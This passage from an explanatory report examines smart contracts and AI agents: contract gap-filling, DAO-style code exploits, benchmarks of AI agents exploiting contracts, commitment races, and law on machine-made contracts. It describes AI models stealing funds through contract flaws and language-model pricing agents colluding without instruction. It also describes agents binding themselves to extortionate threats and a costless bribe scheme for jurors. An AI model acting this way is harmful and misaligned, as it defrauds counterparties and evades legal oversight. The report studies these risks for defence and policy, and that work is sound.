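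Adding more clauses may not be the solution. Contracts between people can be short because law and custom supply the unwritten terms. A caterer doesn't need a clause to know that the food shouldn't make the guests ill. An AI agent could also leave many terms unwritten if it relied on law and custom and understood them as people do.

There is some evidence that language models can predict what contracting parties would have agreed to. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, took real contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, and described an event to which it would apply. They asked lay people, experienced lawyers and AI models to predict what the hidden term provided. Lay people were right about half the time, twice the rate expected from guessing. Experienced lawyers were right 59 percent of the time, and AI models 88 percent.

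Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from knowing what such deals usually contain and one third from the wording of the particular contract. When the parties had chosen something unusual, the models were right only about 60 percent of the time, though still more often than any group of people. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that parties name a model in a "choice of model" clause.

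A smart contract could use a model chosen this way to fill its own gaps. However, the results may be too encouraging, because the parties had considered and agreed on every hidden term. If neither side thought about an event, there is no agreed term to recover. Nobody was trying to mislead the models either, whereas a party with money at stake might draft the rest of the contract to influence their answers.

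### The DAO theft

Flaws in code can be worse than gaps. A court may be able to correct an obvious mistake in a written contract, but a program executes the mistake.

The best-known example is The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. Its investors were supposed to vote on which projects to finance, and in spring 2016 they put in ether worth about $150 million. Under the fund's terms, the code took precedence over any description of it. On 17 June 2016 someone used a flaw in the code to move about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the total and then worth more than $50 million, into a separate program that ran under the same rules. In an anonymous letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that this wasn't theft because the code allowed it.

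Those rules prevented anyone from withdrawing the ether for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's developers time to write software that moved it to a program from which investors could reclaim it. On 20 July most of the network switched to the new software. A minority believed that nobody should rewrite the ledger and kept running the old software. The attacker still owns the ether on their version of the ledger, now known as Ethereum Classic.

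The reversal required most of the people running the network to agree, and they haven't agreed to another since. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled a program that many shared wallets depended on, locking up more than 500,000 ether, then worth about $150 million. Proposals to change the ledger again failed and the owners never got the money back, so a seller who lost 100 to a coding error could not expect a reversal either.

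### How well AI agents find flaws

Attackers can now use AI agents to look for flaws. Late in 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues introduced SCONE-bench, a set of 405 smart contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. They gave ten AI models an hour per attempt to exploit copies of the contracts on simulated blockchains. Between them, the models took money from 207 of the contracts.

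Some of the models may have been trained on accounts of the original attacks, so Xiao and colleagues looked separately at 34 contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. Three of the models exploited 19 of these between them, for a simulated $4.6 million. Two of the contracts accounted for 92 percent of that sum, so the total is a poor measure of how much an attacker could take through a typical flaw.

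These contracts were all known to be vulnerable. In a harder test, Xiao and colleagues had two models examine 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, together worth $3,694. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, so an attacker would have profited by just over $200. For one flaw, the researchers couldn't find a way to contact the developer, and four days later a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

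Examining a contract costs about $1.22, and each flaw found costs more than $1,700, so nobody would search for a flaw in a single escrow holding $100. But developers often reuse code, and if a thousand small jobs used the same escrow program, a flaw in it would put $100,000 at risk.

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a test of attack and defence, built with the investment firm Paradigm from 117 serious flaws reported by human auditors. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 71 percent of the attack tasks, compared with 33.3 percent for GPT-5, which came out about six months earlier. Agents did worse at finding and repairing flaws. They sometimes stopped looking after finding one flaw, and had difficulty removing a subtle flaw without breaking something else. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) cites slightly different figures from a version with 120 flaws, in which the best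 agents exploited 72.2 percent of a selected subset and detected 45.6 percent of all the flaws.

OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that sells security audits, soon questioned these scores. It pointed out that most of the audit reports were public before the models' training ended, so a model might remember a flaw instead of discovering it. It also examined some of the newest entries and concluded that at least four of the supposedly serious flaws couldn't be exploited. OpenZeppelin has an interest in doubting its automated competitors, but for each of the four it gave a technical reason that others can check.

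Peng and colleagues, one of whom works for another blockchain security company, ran a stricter test using 22 real attacks that took place after the release of every model they tested. The best agent detected 65 percent of the flaws, but in 110 attempts no agent carried out a complete, profitable attack. This is hard to reconcile with the 19 successes out of 34 on SCONE-bench. The set-up may explain the difference. Xiao and colleagues allowed each model up to eight attempts and gave it information about the contract's balances and markets, while Peng and colleagues made agents gather such information themselves. Both tests used models that are now out of date, and current ones are probably better at both attack and defence.

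### What audits and proofs can catch

Defenders have the advantage of going first, since they can scan a contract before anyone puts money in it, and each scan costs them as little as it costs an attacker. Agents reliably catch common mistakes. All or nearly all of the agents detected six of the 22 flaws that Peng and colleagues collected, so a scan before launch might have prevented the losses from those six.

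Defenders are at a disadvantage because they have to find every flaw, while an attacker needs only one. The best agent that Peng and colleagues tested on the EVMbench tasks found 47.5 percent of the flaws. If a contract had three flaws and the agent had that chance of finding each one independently, it would find all three only about 11 percent of the time. Peng and colleagues recommend using agents for a first check and leaving the final judgment to human auditors. Hints from people raised one agent's score on the attack tasks from 65.2 to 95.7 percent.

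A machine-checked proof can establish more than any audit because it covers every possible input. For the small job, developers might prove that the escrow never pays out more than it received, and that the money can go only to the buyer or the seller. Proofs of this kind could have prevented some very large losses. In November 2025 an attacker took more than $120 million from Balancer, a program for trading cryptocurrencies, by exploiting a flaw in how it rounded numbers. Developers would have found the flaw if somebody had thought to require a proof that no trader could gain from rounding. As AI models get better at writing proofs, more developers should be able to afford them.

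A proof establishes only the properties that somebody wrote down. An escrow can satisfy both properties above and still pay a seller who has done nothing. Proofs, including the Airlock's, also depend on assumptions about the world outside the program. A proof that assumed bidders would always compete would have missed the problem with Maker's auctions in 2020.

Proofs could also make it safer to amend a contract. If every update must include a proof that it meets the original specification, as Dickerson and colleagues proposed, developers can repair a rounding error without gaining the power to take the contract's funds. But if the mistake is in the specification itself, the rule blocks the repair, and someone needs the authority to override it.

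Some of the largest thefts rely on deceiving people rather than on a flaw in a contract's code. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, by deceiving the people who approved its transfers, more than ten times the Balancer loss. SCONE-bench leaves out thefts that relied on deceiving people or stealing their keys, so its results don't measure this danger. An AI agent that approves payments could be deceived too, even if secure hardware prevents anyone from copying its key.

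## Binding commitments used for threats, bribes and collusion

A contract program with flawless code can still do harm, because people can use it to make threats as well as promises. If a device lets a seller prove it will deliver, a similar device lets an extortionist prove they will carry out a threat. Schelling (1956) wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

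One of Schelling's examples is a house worth $20,000 to the buyer. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with an outsider that it will pay no more than $16,000, and will forfeit $5,000 if it does. Paying even slightly more than $16,000 would then cost the buyer over $21,000, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling noted that the seller could pay the outsider a modest sum to cancel the bet. A smart contract can prevent this by sending the penalty to accounts that any stranger can empty, as Holden and Malani proposed, so that the seller has no specific person to pay off.

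### The race to commit first

Suppose two parties can share 100 if they agree on how to divide it, and get nothing otherwise. One party has irrevocably bound itself to refuse anything less than 99. If the other knows this and is still free to choose, it does better to take 1 than to get nothing. But if both have bound themselves to refuse less than 99, no division is acceptable to both, and they get nothing. In the small job, a seller who has bound itself to refuse any price below 129 leaves the buyer with a gain of 1 out of 60.

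Each side therefore wants to commit first. Schelling imagined people bargaining by letter, where an offer becomes final when one side signs it but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives, so both may sign before either letter comes. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a version in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of something, and each finds out too late that the other has done the same.

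This pressure is weaker, and does much less damage, when each side demands less. Suppose two uncommitted parties would split the 100 equally, and let p be the chance that the other side has already bound itself to the same demand. Committing to 99 yields 99(1 − p) on average, while staying flexible yields p + 50(1 − p), so committing is better unless p is above 98 percent. If each side commits with exactly that probability, neither can gain by changing its plan, and each gets about 2 on average instead of 50. With a demand of 60, committing is better only if p is below 20 percent, and each side then gets 48 on average.

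In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that advanced AI systems could get caught in commitment races. He is concerned with agents that choose only by expected consequences. They will threaten anyone likely to give in, and will themselves give in to credible threats, unless they have a reputation to protect. They would all benefit from thinking longer before they commit, but each has a reason to commit early, while it still knows little. In his example, two AIs separately bind themselves to punish bullies, but they define bullying slightly differently and end up at war when they meet years later.

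Kokotajlo answers the objection that people seldom ruin each other this way by pointing out that an AI can make a lifelong commitment by changing its code, which no person can do. He called his claims vague and weakly held when he published them, but added in 2020 that he considered the problem one of the most important to think about. The problem remains unsolved. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means superintelligent AI) proposed a solution in April 2025, but its author reported a potentially fatal flaw within days.

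A blockchain can prevent some of these deadlocks because it records all commitments in sequence. A party can publish a program that binds it to demand 99 only if the other side hasn't already committed. The first party to commit still has an advantage, and the blockchain doesn't help with commitments that AIs make privately.

### Threats made with smart contracts

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models games in which players can publish programs that act for them. Having the first chance to publish is never a disadvantage, because a player can always publish an empty program, but it may leave the other players worse off. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) gives a simple example in which one player owns a coin and the other can destroy everything.

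```
The owner decides:
├── hand over the coin ......... owner 0, other player 1
└── keep the coin; then the other player decides:
    ├── do nothing ............. owner 1, other player 0
    └── destroy everything ..... both lose everything
```

Without a contract, the owner keeps the coin, because the other player would never choose to destroy itself. But if the other player first publishes a program that destroys everything unless the coin arrives, the owner hands it over, so the threat works without being carried out.

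The double-deposit escrow for the small job has the same structure. A buyer who demands 150 before confirming delivery may be bluffing, because refusing to confirm would hurt the buyer too. But if the buyer proves through remote attestation that only its agent can confirm, and that the agent will never do so without the 150, the seller loses 120 by paying and 270 by refusing. A buyer could use the same hardware to resist extortion or to commit it, so a seller should find out what the buyer's agent has bound itself to do before locking up any money.

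Landis and Schwartzbach found an attack on a simplified version of Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari's escrow for digital files. The seller in this escrow publishes a fingerprint of the file in advance, and a buyer who disputes a correct file loses its deposit. Suppose the price is 100, the file is worth 130 to the buyer, and each side deposits 20. The seller commits to sending the correct file only if the buyer has committed to disputing it. A buyer who refuses gets its money back and gains nothing. A buyer who complies gets the file but loses its deposit, so it gains 10 instead of the 30 it would gain without the dispute.

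The seller earns no more than it would from an honest sale, so only a spiteful seller would attempt the attack. But the attack shows that deposits that ensure honesty in theory may not do so when the parties can publish other contracts. The attack works only if the buyer can bind itself too. Schelling had noticed that being unable to make an enforceable promise can protect a person from extortion. Landis and Schwartzbach also examined an escrow that sends disputes to an oracle, and found that it resists such attacks. The oracle sometimes makes mistakes, so a seller who forced a false dispute might lose it.

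### Promises that one side makes alone

Offers of payment can cause trouble even if nobody makes a threat. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000; final version 2005) showed that two parties can't always escape a prisoner's dilemma, even if each can bind itself to pay the other for cooperating.

In their example, two people each decide whether to contribute to something both will use. Contributing costs 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each person, and the second is worth another 3. Each gains 2 if both contribute, but if only one does, that person loses 1 and the other gains 4. Each therefore prefers not to contribute, whatever the other does.

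If two people each promise to pay the other 2 for contributing, both are willing to contribute. But the first person can do better by instead offering 1.1 for every contribution, including their own, while the second person's promise stays the same.

| | Second contributes | Second doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First contributes | First 1.8, second 2.2 | First −0.1, second 3.1 |
| First doesn't | First 2.9, second 0.1 | First 0, second 0 |

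By promising to pay if they contribute, the first person makes contributing unattractive to themselves. The second person sees this and contributes alone, for a gain of 0.1. The first gains 2.9, but the combined gain falls from 4 to 3. The second person could do the same. Each can secure almost 3 by being the only one to make promises, and no outcome gives both of them that much, so the efficient promises aren't stable. In some other versions of the prisoner's dilemma, one-sided promises do work.

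Such promises can even spoil a game that already had a good outcome. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, consider two drivers heading towards each other. The pair does best if the first swerves and the second goes straight, which is worth 1 to the first and 2 to the second. If the first driver makes a binding promise to pay the second 20 in exactly that case, the first certainly won't swerve, so the second has to. The first then gets 2, the second gets nothing, and the first never has to pay.

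Geffner and colleagues prevent this by adding a vote after the promises that lets any party cancel them all. Suppose a joint project gives one party 10 and costs the other 3, and both lose 2 if only one takes part. If the first party promises to pay the second 6 and both approve, the first gains 4 and the second gains 3. If the first party promises less, the second can cancel the deal, leaving both with 0. Any division of the largest possible total gain can be stable in this way if it leaves everyone better off than some equilibrium of the original game.

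It may be unrealistic to let people cancel each other's binding promises. Geffner and colleagues therefore propose building up the payment in steps of at most 1, with everyone's agreement needed to continue. After six steps the first party has promised the full 6. If either party departs from the plan, both abandon the project. A single promise of 1 cannot undermine that response, because taking part alone costs 2. The parties still have to agree on a division, and if there are three or more, someone may stay out of the talks and benefit from what the others agree.

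### Bribes and cartels

The need for consent protects only the people who must agree to a contract. A seller can sign a contract to bribe a juror without the buyer's consent, and firms can sign one to form a cartel without their customers' consent.

Schelling pointed out that a compulsory secret ballot protects voters from coercion because they can't prove how they voted. UMA's token holders, however, reveal their votes after voting closes, so a program could check the votes and pay bribes automatically, without voters needing to trust the briber.

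The bribe may even cost nothing, through a trick blockchain developers have known for years. Suppose each juror earns 10 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. The seller of the small job has delivered, but the buyer publishes a program that will pay 11 to any juror who votes "not delivered" and ends up in the minority.

| Juror's vote | Most others vote "delivered" | Most others vote "not delivered" |
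|---|---|---|
| "Delivered" | 10 | 0 |
| "Not delivered" | 11 | 10 |

Each juror earns more by lying, whatever the others do. If all the jurors lie, they are in the majority, so the court pays them and the buyer gets its whole bribe fund back. The bribe might fail if jurors care about the truth or the value of the court's tokens, or if the seller offers a bribe for honest votes. Appeals to larger juries force the briber to lock up more money. A seller could also bribe validators, who decide which transactions enter a blockchain, to leave out the buyer's dispute until the deadline passes.

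Cartels have traditionally been fragile, partly because courts won't enforce an agreement to fix prices. Suppose two sellers can each do the small job for 70, and agree to charge 125 and share the work equally. Each earns 27.50 per job on average. A seller who secretly charges 124 wins every job and earns 54, so each is tempted to cheat. If both put a deposit of 27 per job into a program that confiscates it from anyone who quotes less than 125, undercutting no longer pays. But the program can only penalize quotes it has access to, so a private discount could still break the cartel.

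*Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes how blockchain users could collude to pay less for space in a block. Users normally bid against each other to get their transactions into the next block. One user could publish a contract that guarantees that user a place for almost nothing and forces most of the others into a lottery for the remaining space. All the users would benefit because they would stop bidding up the price, and the people who run the network would lose income. The attack works in theory if the highest bidders don't value their places much more than the middle bidders do.

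Sellers' agents may not need a contract to keep prices high. In simulations, pricing algorithms, including some built on language models, can settle on prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. A deposit would make such prices more stable, and programs that read each other's code might too. But a published contract would give a regulator clearer evidence of collusion than two algorithms that happen to charge the same price.

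### Ways to resist

One response is to refuse to reward threats. Schelling advised showing stubbornness before the other side commits, because showing it afterwards does no good. An AI agent could prove in advance that it ignores threats, or that it gives in too rarely for them to be worthwhile. If it accepts a demand for 99 out of 100 only half the time, the other side gets 49.50 on average, slightly less than the 50 it would get by asking for an equal split.

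In a LessWrong discussion of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, one commenter expected smart agents to use a policy of this kind to solve the problem. DiGiovanni answered that the other side may have committed to its threat before learning about the policy, because it expected a softer one. The threat would then be a mistake that the other side couldn't take back.

Safe Pareto improvements are meant to limit the damage when that happens. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer formalized the idea in 2022. DiGiovanni defines one as a change in how agents bargain that leaves them all better off, whatever their original strategies were. For example, two AIs could bargain as before but agree that if they fail to reach a deal, they will accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

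Another version gives an agent a surrogate goal. Suppose criminals threaten to delete a company's customer records unless its agent pays them. The company could design the agent to care slightly more about a worthless file than about the records. Criminals who know this have more reason to threaten the file. The agent pays about as often as before, but if it refuses and the criminals carry out the threat, the company loses only the worthless file.

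The company now has less reason to pay, however. If the agent starts refusing more often, the criminals will go back to threatening the records, so they need to be able to verify that it hasn't become more likely to refuse. The parties may also prefer different safe Pareto improvements, which gives them something new to bargain over. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use such methods by default, but worries that the AIs or their developers will rule these methods out by committing too early.

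The remaining option is to restrict which contracts people can use. Courts do this by refusing to enforce bargains made under duress or for an illegal purpose, but a program carries out whatever terms it contains. Jackson and Wilkie expected institutions to restrict side contracts where one-sided promises lead to bad results. A marketplace for AI agents could require the consent of everyone whose payoffs a contract changes, limit the size of one-sided promises, or run only contracts it has examined.

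These rules would be hard to enforce outside the marketplace. An agent could make its threat through a program on an open blockchain, as the dishonest seller does in Goharshady's attack on two-party escrow. A program's purpose is also hard to tell from its code. A program that pays jurors who vote "not delivered" and are outvoted is a bribe if the work arrived, but protects honest jurors against a corrupt majority if it didn't.

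## What the law does with contracts made and executed by machines

A court can look past a program's code and consider what the parties intended, but it needs a person or a company to give orders to, and an AI agent is neither.

### Who answers for an agent's agreement

An AI agent generally can't own money, sue anyone or make a contract in its own name. The law treats it as a tool, so its agreements bind its principal. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's attempt to blame its chatbot for misinforming a customer about discounted fares for bereaved travelers. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal awarded the customer about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

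An agent can act through a company, as ClawBank's agents do. A company is a legal person, so the contract binds it, but a seller can usually collect only from the company's assets.

In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, allows two programs to form a contract even if no person reviews their actions or the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly protects contracts made by "electronic agents" if the agent's actions are legally attributable to the person to be bound. The 1999 act's drafters had programs with preset rules in mind, but they added in a comment that courts could adapt the definition of "electronic agent" if artificial intelligence produced programs that acted autonomously.

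The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on legal reform, concluded in 2021 that existing law could handle smart contracts without new legislation. If the terms are in code, a court can ask what they would mean to a reasonable person who understands code. Parliament has since passed the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, which confirms that digital assets such as bitcoins can be property even though they don't fit the two traditional categories. In a 2025 discussion paper, the Law Commission raised the possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality but didn't recommend it.

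The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). It has no force in a country that hasn't enacted it. Under the model law, nobody can challenge a contract solely because no person reviewed it or because its terms are in computer code. The parties can agree on how to decide whose action a program's output is. If they don't, the output counts as the action of the person who used the program to produce it, even if the result was unexpected.

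Suppose the buyer of the small job rents its agent from a software company. The guide mentions several factors that could identify the user, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. These would normally identify the buyer as the user, so the seller can demand its 100 from the buyer. The buyer cannot excuse a breach on the ground that a machine committed it. The buyer may have a separate claim against the software company, which the model law leaves to other rules.

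### Trades at 250 times the market price

A principal may still object that its program made an absurd contract. The best-known decision on this is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that constantly quoted prices. The programmer had included a fallback, so that when the program lacked enough market data to calculate a price, it would offer to sell ether at 10 bitcoins each. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoins.

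In April 2017 Quoine failed to update some of its systems after a password change, and its program stopped supplying orders to the market. With few orders left, B2C2's program switched to the fallback price. Meanwhile, the exchange's software calculated that some customers who had borrowed money to trade no longer had enough collateral. It automatically closed their positions by buying ether at the best price available, which was now B2C2's. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoins, then worth roughly $3.7 million, for about 309 ether.

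Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, although its terms described completed orders as irreversible. It had posted a notice reserving the right to cancel trades at abnormal prices, but when B2C2 sued, the trial court found that the notice had never become part of the contract.

Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the customers who bought the ether had made a mistake. In Singapore, one side's mistake about a term can undo a contract if the other side knew about it, or in some cases should have known and took unfair advantage. But no person on either side knew about the trades as they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

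According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, four of the five judges asked whether the programmer had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the program's offer, and whether he had acted to exploit this. They considered his knowledge from when he wrote the program until the trades took place, while the trial judge had considered only what he knew when he wrote it. A programmer who discovers an error and leaves the program running to profit from it would therefore lose. The judges found that B2C2's programmer had not contemplated anything like this.

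The majority also held that the buyers had made no mistake about the terms. Asia Law Network explains that they had wrongly assumed something about how the platform worked, and that it was up to Quoine to block trades at such prices.

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. *Algorithmic Contracts*, an article in the Singapore Law Review, reports that he would have set a contract aside if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have found it obvious that something fundamental had gone wrong. Under his test, it wouldn't matter when anybody found out.

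B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract, but the appeal court overturned a separate ruling that Quoine had held the bitcoins on trust. The trial judge declined to order Quoine to hand over the coins because the price of bitcoin had risen so much. B2C2 was entitled to damages instead, and the court left the amount for a later hearing.

The majority's approach works for a program like B2C2's, which always gives the same output for the same input. But a language model may make an offer that neither its developer nor its principal imagined. If only the developer's and principal's knowledge counts, the side whose agent profits from an error will usually be safe, because nobody on that side thought about the error.

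An optional article in the UNCITRAL model law is closer to Mance's view. Under it, one party can't rely on what the other's program did if the other party couldn't reasonably have expected the action and the first party knew, or should have known, that the other didn't expect it. If the buyer's agent offers 25,000 for the small job, the seller should realise that something is wrong and can't hold the buyer to the offer. If the agent offers 125, the buyer probably has to pay, because the price is poor but believable.

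It isn't clear how courts would apply the first condition to AI agents. Language models are known to act strangely at times, so a seller could argue that the buyer should have expected a strange offer. UNCITRAL partly answers this in the guide by telling courts to consider the particular action in its circumstances. The American statute of 1999 is narrower. It lets a person undo a mistake made while dealing with someone else's program if the program gave no chance to correct it, but it doesn't let a principal undo an error made by its own program.

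### The Mango Markets case

A more recent decision concerns Avraham Eisenberg, who deliberately exploited Mango Markets, a lending and trading program on a blockchain. In October 2022 he used two accounts to take both sides of a large bet on the program's token. He then bought enough of the token elsewhere to raise its price more than tenfold in under an hour. The program counted the gain as collateral and let him withdraw about $110 million that other people had deposited. Eisenberg called this a highly profitable trading strategy.

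A New York jury convicted Eisenberg of fraud and market manipulation in 2024, but in May 2025 the trial judge threw out all three convictions. Two failed because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. On the third, wire fraud, the judge acquitted him because there wasn't enough evidence that he had made a false statement. Mango Markets had no rules against what he did, and the program didn't require him to promise anything. It calculated the value of his collateral by its own formula and lent accordingly.

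The attacker in the DAO theft had also argued that the code allowed it. Eisenberg's acquittal gives this argument some support, but only in a criminal case about false statements, where the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A program's operators could make fraud easier to prove by requiring users to accept written rules and confirm that they are following those rules.

Eisenberg had meanwhile returned about $67 million under a deal that Mango's token holders approved. A company connected with the project later sued to cancel the deal, arguing that he had obtained it by duress. Although the transfers had worked as programmed, the parties still needed a court to decide who should keep the money.

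### What courts still decide

A program can finish a transaction without settling whether it should stand. The table gives examples of what may happen afterwards.

| Ground | Example | What a court may do |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | A buyer's agent offers 25,000 instead of 100, and the seller notices | Cancel the contract and order repayment |
| Fraud | A seller passes the program's test with fabricated data | Cancel the contract or award damages |
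| Duress | A buyer refuses to confirm delivery until the seller pays it 150 | Order the buyer to return the 150 |
| Illegality | Two sellers lock up deposits to enforce a price-fixing agreement | Refuse to enforce the agreement and fine them |
| Consumer rights | A consumer in the EU cancels an eligible online order within 14 days | Order a refund, even if the code allows none |
| Insolvency | A failing company pays one favoured creditor just before bankruptcy | Recover the payment for all the creditors |
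| Ownership | A program transfers a token that supposedly represents a house | Follow the land register |

Insolvency rules are particularly hard to build into a program because they protect people who never signed the contract. In the United States, filing for bankruptcy automatically bars most creditors from collecting what they are owed. A lending program that receives no notice of the filing could still sell the borrower's collateral, and the court would have to deal with the sale afterwards.

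Ownership of physical things also depends on more than the ledger. A program can give someone control of a token, but in England a buyer becomes the legal owner of registered land only when the Land Registry records the transfer. Someone who unknowingly buys a stolen bicycle generally has to return it, whatever the program recorded. By contrast, more than thirty American states have adopted rules under which an honest buyer who takes control of certain digital tokens can usually keep them, even if they had been stolen from an earlier owner.

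### Who has to sue

Without automatic payment, a buyer who thinks the work is bad can keep its 100 and the seller has to sue, but if a program has already paid the seller, the buyer has to sue. Whoever sues normally has to find the other party, prove the case and pay for the lawsuit while the other party has the money.

Suppose a court would side with the buyer 60 percent of the time, and the claimant can't recover the cost of suing. At the OECD average, suing for 100 costs 21.50. If the buyer still has the money, the seller's lawsuit is worth 40 − 21.50, or 18.50, so the buyer can settle for about that much and keep 81.50. If the seller has the money, the buyer's lawsuit is worth 60 − 21.50, or 38.50, and the seller can settle for that.

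The buyer is therefore 43 worse off when the seller has the money, although the facts and the law are the same. That difference is twice the cost of suing. In practice neither side would sue over the small job, so whoever the program paid would probably keep everything.

Quoine avoided this position by reversing the trades on its own records, so B2C2 had to sue. Quoine couldn't have reversed them on a public blockchain. If a recipient refuses to obey a repayment order, a court can seize their other property, but only if it can identify them and has power over them or something they own.

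### Refunds, deposits and damages

A court measures the buyer's loss after the breach, so a refund of the buyer's 100 plus a forfeited deposit matches court damages only if the parties guessed that loss correctly in advance. In the next table, the seller of the small job does nothing and forfeits a deposit of 30.

| What the breach does to the buyer | Refund and deposit | Court damages, before costs |
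|---|---|---|
| The buyer hires someone else for 105 | 130 | 105 |
| The buyer can't find anyone else | 130 | 130 |
| The buyer also loses 500 of profit on another deal, which the seller knew was at risk | 130 | 630 |

The deposit gives the buyer 25 more than it lost in the first case and 500 less than it lost in the last. Courts limit compensation too, usually refusing it for losses that the seller had no reason to foresee or that the buyer could reasonably have avoided. The buyer also has to prove its losses in court, while the program pays the 130 without requiring evidence of harm.

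A very large deposit would cover more of the bad cases, but a court might not uphold it. English courts won't enforce a penalty out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in getting the work done, and American courts generally require the sum to be a reasonable estimate of the loss. A seller who forfeits 1,000 to the buyer over the small job might get some of it back, but would have to sue because the program would already have paid the buyer.

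### A record of what the agents agreed

To apply these rules, a court has to know what the terms were. People who make a deal usually leave emails, drafts and witnesses, but the only evidence of a deal between two agents may be a payment. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* presents a free standard meant to fill this gap. The Association launched the standard in June 2026 with the software company Integra Ledger, and the founding contributors include Google, IBM and the payments company Circle.

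Say the seller of the small job publishes its terms as a file. Before paying, the buyer's agent downloads the file and checks that its fingerprint matches the one in the seller's quote. The payment record then includes the fingerprint, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. If the seller later produces a different version, anyone can check that its fingerprint doesn't match the one in the payment record. The terms can also name the governing law and a way to resolve disputes.

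Legal Context Protocol's draft specification, *The Standard*, requires a website to publish only a link to a downloadable file of terms. The file's fingerprint, a requirement to accept the terms and the details of dispute resolution are all optional. This makes the standard easy to adopt, but a seller who provides only the link could replace the file after the sale, so buyers who want proof of the original terms need the fingerprint.

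The American Arbitration Association states that the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable." The protocol doesn't hold money or block payments, and it can't show whether the seller did the work or whether the buyer's agent had permission to accept the terms. PACT, by comparison, makes liability for failure a required term. According to Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix A*, Integra's software can add escrow and dispute resolution on a blockchain, but the standard doesn't require either.

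The Association earns its income from resolving disputes, so it benefits if agents' contracts name an arbitrator. Still, a clear record would help in any court. It would help less with small jobs, where even cheap arbitration could cost more than the parties stand to gain. In late 2025 the Association began offering an AI arbitrator, under human supervision, for some construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. Similar services might eventually make small claims affordable to pursue.

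Fisher and McCormack (2026), who run Integra Ledger and the Association, set out the thinking behind the protocol in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*. They argue that companies have built ways for agents to pay without the institutions that let strangers trust one another. McCormack and the law professor David Hoffman make a similar case for legal infrastructure in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026). The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed registering AI agents, much as countries register companies, so that an injured party can find out who is responsible.

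Another approach is to give businesses better contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard clauses, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, for the European Law Institute, which hasn't yet approved them. Such clauses could be useful because the UNCITRAL model law lets the parties decide how to attribute a program's actions and who bears the risk of unexpected ones, and few small businesses would think to write those terms themselves.

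### The EU rule on stopping smart contracts

European law regulates the design of some smart contracts. Article 36 of the European Union's *Data Act* (2023) covers programs that carry out agreements to share data, such as a carmaker's agreement to supply vehicle data to a repair company. It doesn't apply to most other contracts, or to programs that a firm develops only for its own internal use. Vendors have to include a way to stop or interrupt the program safely. The other requirements include resistance to errors and manipulation, access control, and data archiving, according to *smart contract*, a summary by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

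According to the law's introductory text, which the consultancy DATUREX reproduces, stopping a contract implies the consent of both parties. The switch that stops the contract therefore has the same strengths and weaknesses as any amendment by consent, and a party harmed by an error may still have to go to court. Under the same passage, ordinary contract and consumer law continues to apply.

The European Commission has proposed deleting the rule as part of a wider simplification of digital law. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text from May, kept the deletion on the grounds that terms such as "robustness" lack clear definitions and that a stop mechanism may be incompatible with public blockchains. The second reason is overstated, since many blockchain programs already have a pause function, but the rule does conflict with programs designed so that nobody controls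 them.

The European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026) opposes the deletion, arguing that it would remove minimum safeguards and leave a regulatory gap. The draft only advises the two committees in charge. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed on their negotiating position for the whole package on 21 October 2026. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Negotiations on a final text can begin only after that, so vendors still have to comply with Article 36.

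## Agreements between parties that no court can bind

No court can force a great power to honour a treaty. The International Court of Justice has no police, and any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto the Council's attempts to enforce the court's judgments. AI systems can't sue, so a developer can break a promise to a model without facing a lawsuit from it. Self-enforcing commitments would add more in these cases than they do between firms such as Quoine and B2C2, because a court could already order Quoine to pay.

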